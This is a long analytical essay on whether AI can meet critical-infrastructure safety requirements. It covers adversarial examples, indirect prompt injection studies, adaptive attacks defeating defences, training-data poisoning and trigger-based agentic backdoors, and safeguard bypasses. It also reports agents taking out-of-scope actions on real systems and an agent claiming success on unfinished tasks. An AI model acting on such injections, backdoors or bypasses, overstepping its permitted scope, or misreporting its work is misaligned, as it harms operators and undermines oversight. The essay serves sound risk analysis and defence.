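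The guarantee is an average over all images. If a tenth of them are taken at night, a detector could be right on every daytime image, wrong on a tenth of the night images, and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to images that get a single answer, so if only one image in ten does, up to 10 per cent of those answers could be wrong. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10⁻⁹ would require nearly a billion labelled images, because with fewer images the method has to return every possible label every time.

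Both kinds of guarantee weaken when conditions change, because the calibration examples no longer resemble the new cases. Suppose the sets miss the right label on 0.5 per cent of clear images and 10.5 per cent of foggy ones. If 5 per cent of the calibration images were foggy, the average miss rate is the promised 1 per cent. In a month when 40 per cent of images are foggy, the rate rises to 4.5 per cent, and nothing in the output shows the increase.

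Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), proposed adjusting the cut-off after every case, loosening it when the set missed the right answer and tightening it slightly when the set included the right answer. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even as conditions change. The method could suit forecasts of electricity demand, because the true figure is known soon afterwards. It is much less useful for detecting pedestrians from a car, because a miss may only be discovered when the car hits someone.

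Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies committee points out that such detectors depend on the training data having varied in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment. A network that mistakes an overturned lorry for an overhead sign may be highly confident, in which case it won't abstain.

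## Does assurance hold against a deliberate attacker?

Someone who wanted a car to crash could search for scenes that its network gets wrong with high confidence. Earlier calculations assumed that inputs arrive more or less by chance, as weather and traffic do. An attacker chooses them, so even an accurately measured failure rate can be a poor guide to how well a system resists attack.

Suppose the network misreads one image in a billion. At 10 images a second, a car would by chance misread an image about once every three years of continuous driving. An attacker who found such an image and recreated it beside a busy road could fool every passing car. The one-in-a-billion rate would still be correct for ordinary traffic, but it would no longer predict the number of crashes.

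The rule that testers need about 3/r failure-free trials also gives an estimate of how long an attacker would need to search. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, about 3/p tries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is one in a billion, three billion tries would take about 35 days on a copy of the network that handles 1,000 images a second. A skilled attacker would need far fewer tries, because they could use each result to choose the next one.

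Kinds of input that the tests did not cover may be rare in ordinary use, but attackers who control the inputs can supply only those. If they do, the failure rate on familiar inputs no longer matters.

### What an attack does to each kind of evidence

Test records lose the most value, because they sample the inputs that people normally supply. A longer record of the same kind barely helps.

Proofs hold up best against a deliberate attacker because they cover every input in a stated range, including those an attacker would pick. The seL4 kernel's proof of isolation applies to a hostile program as much as to a faulty one. But an attacker can go outside the stated range or break one of the proof's assumptions. For example, a guarantee that an image classifier tolerates small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot.

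A certificate can become outdated even if the product hasn't changed, because someone may discover a new way to attack the product. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER magazine that systems secure on Monday are vulnerable by Wednesday because new vulnerabilities arise on Tuesday. Fixing a vulnerability changes the certified product, which may then need another assessment.

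Redundancy depends on components failing on different inputs, and an attacker can look for one input that defeats them all. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied this in a simulator with three driving models that combine image recognition and a language model. They designed patterns for roadside advertisements that made one model recommend unsafe actions, then tested the patterns on the other two. The patterns were 73 to 91 per cent as effective on the other models as on the original target. They worked on 65 to 79 per cent of the frames in the critical seconds, so the next image could not be relied on to correct the mistake.

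If a pattern fools one model 85 per cent of the time and a second model 68 per cent of the time, both must be wrong at the same time in at least 53 per cent of cases, even if they rarely make the same mistake on ordinary scenes. The experiment used three models that all relied on a single camera, so it doesn't show whether a radar would have prevented the mistakes.

### Manipulated inputs

The National Academies committee describes adversarial attacks as manipulating a system's input rather than the system itself, often too subtly for people to notice. Its examples include stickers that made a network read stop signs as speed limit signs, and medical scans altered in ways radiologists could not see.

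The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers hardened in this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust hardened model classified 93.6 per cent of normal images correctly, but 75.28 per cent under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by about 3 per cent of its range. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, 30 hardened models averaged 73 per cent accuracy on normal images and 47 per cent under attack.

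The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right 99.5 per cent of the time, so the hardened one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on normal images. (Some of the difference comes from the design of the networks. Hardened CIFAR-10 models trailed the best ordinary model by 12 percentage points on average, but trailed ordinary models of the same or similar design by only 7.6.) If we assume that the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, and let a be the share of images that are attacked, hardening reduces the total number of mistakes only if

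0.5 × (1 − a) + 100 × a > 6.4 × (1 − a) + 24.7 × a

which requires a to be above about 7 per cent. Very few cars will ever meet that many attacks. Hardening could still be worthwhile, because an attacker will choose the mistakes that do the most harm, but it could also make the car less safe on an ordinary day.

Attacks on real cars have worked less often than laboratory figures suggest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding traffic signs from four commercial car models. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method (6.67 per cent), compared with an average success rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But they worked every time against certain functions.

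One likely reason for the low rate is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 independent moments has an overall chance of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. The memory also makes faking a sign easier, because the fake has to be detected only once. With a 5 per cent chance at each of the same 20 moments, it would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

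### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it is given as text, and it can confuse the two. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document, email or web page that an AI agent will read. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to a supplier's notice telling the grid assistant to leave a certain alarm out of its summaries.

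*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not clearly more resistant.

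At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the 3/p rule gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one success after only about 600 independent tries. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so contestants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for a single exchange, because contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers rarely can. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

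In an earlier competition, the average success rate understated what a deliberate attacker could do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which some 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, made a model break a policy. That average includes everyone's failed experiments, whereas a real attacker would start with what had already worked. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to break nearly every policy tested on most models.

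Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

A smaller comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found that fixed attacks on one small model succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 41.8 per cent. The adaptive tests used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, while the fixed tests used 420, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive testing is still limited.

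One defence held in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Ordinary program code checked each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. If those 15,000 attacks had been random trials, they would support a leak rate below one in 5,000, but a cleverer attacker might still find a way round the check.

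The result supports putting a small trusted gate around an untrusted model. It also shows that such a gate works best when a program can easily check the model's output, for example by searching a reply for a known secret or calculating whether a switching plan would overload a line. A program would have much more trouble deciding whether a summary had left out something the operator needed to know.

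### Poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone deploys it. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anybody can publish. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 planted the backdoor in models of every size tested.

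Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The experiment suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the model. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The experiment only tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it used a backdoor that does little harm.

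Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack. They trained models of three sizes on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The attack worked on more prompts as model size increased. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1 per cent of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9 per cent and the largest on 92.7 per cent. The largest model's result implies an average success rate of at least about 8 per cent per try.

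Tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability. The trigger was text that would occur naturally on one organisation's computers. An agent could therefore perform very well in tests anywhere else and then fail on its first day at that organisation.

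Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of poisoned text, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. But their largest model still issued the command on some prompts when they cut the amount to about 500,000. Both groups put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor still worked after three further stages of clean training. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. But in one test in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences deactivated a backdoor from the previous stage. A power company that buys a model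 usually can't tell which of these cases the model resembles.

Training data is one part of an AI supply chain, which Thapa and colleagues define as everything needed to build and run a system, including model weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels. An attacker who compromises a shared supplier can deliberately cause a common-cause failure and time it to do the most damage. Thapa and colleagues report that tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature, so operators often cannot identify everything they depend on.

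Information about the network and its models can also leak out. Staff who paste fault reports into an unapproved chatbot may reveal how the network is laid out. Attackers can send a model many questions and use the answers to build an imitation of it, which gives them the private copy they need to rehearse an attack and carry out a long search.

### AI as an attacker

AI also makes conventional computer attacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company network in which the AI has to complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Another, "Cooling Tower", represents operational technology.

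In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that this version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both got stuck on the office computers that lead to the control system, so the result did not show that the control system itself was hard to attack. By May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

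With only ten attempts, a result of 3 successes is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, an attacker doesn't need much reliability. A grid assistant that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would be too unreliable for an operator to use, but an attacker who could try five times would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. The networks in these tests were small and undefended, and the AI started with access to them. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent the next one.

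AI cyber capability has grown faster than AISI expected, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the revised trend, though AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

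Developers try to stop customers from misusing these abilities, with mixed success. AISI's researchers took six hours to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards with a method that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Such safeguards also offer little protection once similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Those models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that the gap had narrowed, although its comparison did not cover the latest jump in abilities.

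In several tests during 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside their test environments without permission. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 of its own runs.

### Why repairs take months

Simonovich says that AI can now find and exploit a vulnerability in 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He gives no source for either figure, and recovering from an attack is not the same as installing a repair. But repairs are likely to be slow too. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure has to run continuously, leaves little time for testing, and often connects old equipment to new. A power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install a software update, and someone first has to check that the update won't disturb the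 plant.

In May 2017, the WannaCry malware attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw 59 days earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

If suppliers announce flaws at a steady rate, the number of known flaws that an operator has yet to repair averages

open flaws = new flaws per month × months to repair each one

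If two serious flaws are found each month and each takes six months to repair, 12 are open at any time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the number rises to 24, even if suppliers fix every flaw promptly. To get back to 12, the operator would have to halve its repair time. Once a supplier stops issuing updates for a product, the number of open flaws in that product can only grow.

### Whether AI will favour defenders

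Optimists reply that AI can find and repair the flaws before release. A software maker has the source code and can search it before attackers see the product, and one repair protects every customer. At the August 2025 final of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

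How much a maker gains by using AI to find and remove flaws depends on whether attackers find different ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the maker's AI removes 95, and an attacker's AI has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the other five, independently. The attacker still has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the maker removes 99, the chance falls to 20 per cent. If the attacker's AI finds only flaws that the maker's AI has also found and removed, the attacker finds nothing to exploit. The similarity between AI models that weakens voting therefore helps the maker here, but only until attackers get a better model.

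Defenders also need access to the best models. According to *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, more than 100 technology, security and financial firms have asked governments and AI developers to give infrastructure operators more access. IANS advisers think it will be harder to turn these tools into working defences, which requires trained staff and sound basic security. The OT Cyber Coalition also recommends AI-based defences for operational technology.

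The optimists' argument is strong for phones and cloud services, whose makers can update them in days, but much weaker for a grid controller installed 20 years ago. The controller's maker may have gone out of business, and the device may lack the memory to run a corrected program. Simonovich also expects many suppliers to concentrate on current versions and abandon older ones, which would leave operators with a glut of unsupported software. Controllers like this stay in service for decades while attackers' models keep improving, so a search that found no vulnerabilities in 2026 offers little reassurance about 2040.

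Better tools for repairing software do not solve the problem of manipulated inputs, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct when a network misreads a sign or a language model follows instructions in an untrusted document. Adversarial training has made networks harder to fool but less accurate, and attackers have repeatedly beaten defences against malicious instructions to language models. AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in new conventional software well before it does so in old equipment or in learned components.

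Operators of old equipment will have to depend mostly on isolation and practised recovery. SANS reports that the same intrusions were slower, easier to detect and easier to manage in industrial networks that had a defensible structure. An operator who can't repair an old controller can also put a small, modern gateway in front of it that passes only commands within fixed limits. The gateway becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs its own updates. It protects the controller only if no forgotten modem or maintenance laptop offers another way in.

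## How far current AI systems fall short of the requirement

Even without being attacked, current AI systems make more mistakes than critical systems can tolerate. The best-known estimate of the gap comes from the National Academies committee, which compares an image classifier's 97.0 per cent accuracy with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹. The classifier's 3 per cent error rate is 30 million times higher than the required rate, but the two figures measure different things.

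### Why the two figures are hard to compare

The 97.0 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With only one guess, the same network was right 84.3 per cent of the time.

The units also differ, since the 3 per cent is a rate per image and 10⁻⁹ is usually a rate per hour. A car that processed 10 images a second with that error rate would get 1,080 images wrong every hour. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, the car's failure rate would be about a trillion times the required limit.

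But an ImageNet score is very weak evidence about the safety of a car. Most wrong answers do no harm. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, and a car that mistakes one terrier for another can still brake for it. When Olga Russakovsky and colleagues tested a trained person on 1,500 ImageNet pictures in 2015, he was wrong on 5.1 per cent of them, even with five guesses at each. That is worse than the network, yet human drivers travelling at 25 miles an hour are involved in only about one death per three million hours. They look again, slow down when they are unsure, and know what to expect on a road.

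The comparison is more useful for showing how many mistakes the rest of the car has to catch. If one in 1,000 of the wrong answers concerns something important, such as a pedestrian, there is about one dangerous mistake an hour. The rest of the car would have to catch all but one in 3.6 million of these mistakes to match human drivers, and all but about one in a billion to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The committee doesn't expect system design alone to meet the requirement. It finds that learned components fall short partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It wants components that maintain a verified level of accuracy in all their operating conditions. A component that averages 97 per cent accuracy could still be much less accurate in snow at night.

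### What 15 AI agents scored

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for AI agents. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent runs an airline's customer service desk and can issue refunds or change bookings. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

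The researchers ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each. They made the agent's tools fail 20 per cent of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. Another AI model checked the records for broken rules. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on each measure in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

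| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Similar use of time and money | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
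| Robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | More confident about successes than failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Combined score for confidence (Brier) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

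To calculate outcome consistency, they take the share p of runs in which the agent completes a task and compute

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent passes 90 per cent of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. A task that it always fails scores 1, so a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent succeeds. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks but scored 0.80, probably because it failed so consistently. Using five runs also overstates consistency slightly. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent on a task will score about 0.71 on average over five runs, rather than 0.64.

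Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate better, but their consistency hardly improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

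The confidence scores cast doubt on designs in which a component abstains when it is unsure. The ninth row gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it passed than about one it failed, so random confidence levels would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. A grid assistant with that score would refer requests to an operator almost at random, and many of its mistakes would go through unreviewed.

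Even the agent with the best record broke a rule in about 1 in 100 tasks. At one task a minute, that would be a violation roughly every hour and 40 minutes. Most violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

The headline result is easy to misread because the overall score is meant to measure how an agent behaves once the effect of its accuracy is removed. In the usual engineering sense, an agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks is much more reliable than one that completes 17 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not this classical measure, which they think nobody can yet apply to a general-purpose agent because there is no agreed definition of its failures, its mix of tasks or its operating conditions.

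The study therefore contains no failure rate to compare with 10⁻⁹, but it does give good evidence that developers cannot rely on rising accuracy to make the remaining failures easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is perfect, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. One may always fail the same tasks, which engineers can then block, while the other fails different tasks each time.

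The team excluded deliberate attacks, so the scores describe agents under favourable conditions. It also ran each set of tasks with only one kind of supporting software, and different software could change the results. Even measuring accuracy was difficult. Before publishing the final results, the team had to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer and in copies online.

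### Newer models

The tracker does not cover the newest models, and the results available for them mostly measure success. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 per cent, a difference of four tasks between the highest and lowest of the three. These results show that developers are still far from a model that can be left alone with such work. The scores are lower than those in the Princeton study, but the tasks are probably harder, so the difference doesn't mean that newer models are worse.

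Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* comes closer to measuring reliability. The best model it tested, GPT-5.5, completed 52 per cent of routine office tasks on all five attempts. Toloka found that retrying many of the failed tasks produced the same wrong answer, and that the agent reported success whether or not it had completed the task. Rival companies' models also tended to fail the same tasks, which limits how many errors a vote among them could catch. Both companies sell data and services to AI developers and have an interest in showing that models still need improvement, so their figures deserve some caution.

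### Time horizons at 50, 80 and 99 per cent

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate varies with the length of a task, defined as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it achieves a given success rate. METR times experts on software tasks and runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent as the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

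*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons have since grown faster. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably.

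A component that fails half the time is no use in a control room, and the time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, so the 50 per cent horizon had grown almost fivefold and the 80 per cent horizon less than twofold. METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But in May 2026 AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months.

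METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts the 50 and 80 per cent horizons but none at 99 per cent or above, so any such figure has to be extrapolated. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent may be equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its 99 per cent horizon would then be about a seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon, or about 4 minutes for Opus 4.5. But the same assumption predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, and METR measured 27. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both measured points, gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 seconds.

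Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Under the 3/p rule, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of a single length without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent at that length, and METR has somewhat more than 100 tasks of all lengths. A few tasks with wrong answer keys would be enough to make a measured success rate of 99 per cent impossible. The requirement for a reactor protection system is ten times stricter than a 1 per cent failure rate, and nobody has measured a general-purpose agent's horizon even at 99 per cent reliability.

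### How much authority AI has today

Organisations are using AI in critical infrastructure all the same. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AI agents manage complex tasks in nearly every critical sector, including telecommunications, banking and health care. It also reports more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the US public sector, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects. Neither claim shows how much an AI can do without a person's approval, since managing a task could mean anything from drafting a repair schedule to opening a valve.

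CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes AI tools that help grid operators, utilities and consumers cut costs and improve performance, and warns that they bring new kinds of risk. The National Academies committee lists uses in electricity generation, transmission, maintenance and household energy management. A bad demand forecast usually costs money without causing a blackout, because operators keep spare generation ready. Agents that plan and act are at an earlier stage. Al-Refai and colleagues report that they are increasingly proposed for power systems and communication networks, and find the same weaknesses in both, including a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and too little human oversight. Some industrial AI already has more authority than these examples suggest. In the SANS survey, a quarter of operating deployments could write to control systems.

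Telephone companies have gone further with narrow automation. Their software adjusts radio settings and switches off idle cells without human approval, and it can switch a cell back on if traffic rises. Giving a language model authority over the routes for emergency calls would be a much bigger step.

The National Academies committee finds that machine learning in surgery mostly handles one part of a procedure, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments or suturing a cut. Researchers have steered a needle automatically inside a living pig. Automation has gone further in diagnosis. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer the patient. In its main trial it missed 13 per cent of cases. That can be acceptable for a disease that usually develops slowly,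 among patients who might otherwise have had no examination.

In these examples, AI has the most authority where a mistake does little harm, can be reversed or is likely to be caught at the next check. Driverless taxis are the main exception. Pendleton and colleagues worry that this caution will not last. They contrast a bank, where a failed model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water.

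### Should AI match machines or people?

How far AI falls short depends on the standard it has to meet, and people disagree about what that should be. Those who would hold it to the human standard point out that people already do these jobs imperfectly. If a driverless car causes half as many deaths per mile as a human driver, keeping it off the road until it is a thousand times safer would lead to avoidable deaths every year. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in a 2017 RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*. In most of the futures they modelled, releasing cars that were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

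The human standard varies a great deal between tasks. HEART, a method that Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s to assess human error in power stations and similar plants, uses a failure rate of about one in 2,500 for a familiar, highly practised task and 55 per cent for an unfamiliar task done at speed. The prototype grid assistant's failure rate of 6.3 per cent is about 160 times the first figure and about a ninth of the second. The tasks aren't equivalent, so these ratios are only illustrative, but AI could plausibly be better than people in an unfamiliar emergency and much worse at routine work.

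The average person can also be a low standard. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 per cent of US road deaths, so a driverless car that only matched the average driver would be more dangerous than a sober one. The public seems to want driverless cars to be safer than human-driven ones. Chinese respondents in a 2019 study by Peng Liu and colleagues wanted them to be four to five times as safe.

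People also cope with change better than comparisons under test conditions suggest. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone.

A stronger argument for the engineered yardstick is that copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 control rooms each face a similar decision every day, and each gets it badly wrong once in 1,000 days. If their human operators err independently, there will be a bad decision somewhere about every ten days, but the chance that ten control rooms err on any given day is less than one in a quadrillion. If all 100 rely on one AI model that fails everywhere on the same days, they will all make the mistake together, on average once in nearly three years. The average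 error rate is the same in both cases, but a grid that can survive the loss of any one line can absorb scattered mistakes and may not survive 100 at once.

This example exaggerates the contrast. Operators share training and procedures, so their errors coincide more often than independent errors would, and control rooms with different equipment would not all give the model the same input. Uniformity also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault in a shared model can correct it everywhere much faster than a country could retrain all its drivers. Still, errors vary more from person to person than between copies of one model, and an average error rate does not measure that difference.

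I think human performance is the right standard for harm that adds up case by case, such as road injuries or missed diagnoses, but not for failures that can hit a whole service at once, where AI replaces both an engineered system and the variety among the people who ran it. A fleet of driverless cars would then have to meet two standards. It should have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and Waymo's record already indicates that its cars do for crashes that cause injuries. A fault that affects every car at once should be as rare as engineers require for failures in an aircraft's critical systems.

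### Whether present trends would close the gap

METR's trend allows a rough estimate of how soon agents might meet such requirements. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If an agent now fails once in 100 attempts at tasks of a fixed length, a tenfold longer horizon would reduce that to about once in 1,000 on Ord's assumption, but only to about once in 400 on the curve through Opus 4.5's two measured points.

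| Growth of the 50% horizon | Assumption about failures | Years to 1 in 10,000 | Years to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | Equal chance in each minute | 2 | 7 |
| Tenfold a year | Curve through Opus 4.5's points | 3.4 | 12 |
| Doubling every 7 months | Equal chance in each minute | 3.9 | 14 |
| Doubling every 7 months | Curve through Opus 4.5's points | 6.6 | 23 |

The one-in-10,000 column is plausible for well-defined tasks. A grid assistant that handled only routine requests might reach that rate within a few years, and its operators could confirm the rate by testing.

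The last column is much weaker. It extends a trend in software tasks across seven powers of ten, the same kind of extrapolation that made Butler and Finelli's repair curve so unconvincing. The trend also depends on modelling choices. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, argues that under the curve METR assumes, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly appear to continue the trend. The tenfold estimate also comes with a forecast that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, as the type of training behind the recent gains begins to take up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

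The estimates also assume that failures on short, familiar tasks decline at the same rate as the horizon grows. The Princeton results give some reason to doubt this, since consistency barely improved over two years while accuracy rose steadily. Rare failures may come from causes that more capable models do not remove, such as an ambiguous instruction or an outdated map of the grid. Even if an agent did fail only once in a billion requests, its operators could not practically confirm this by testing.
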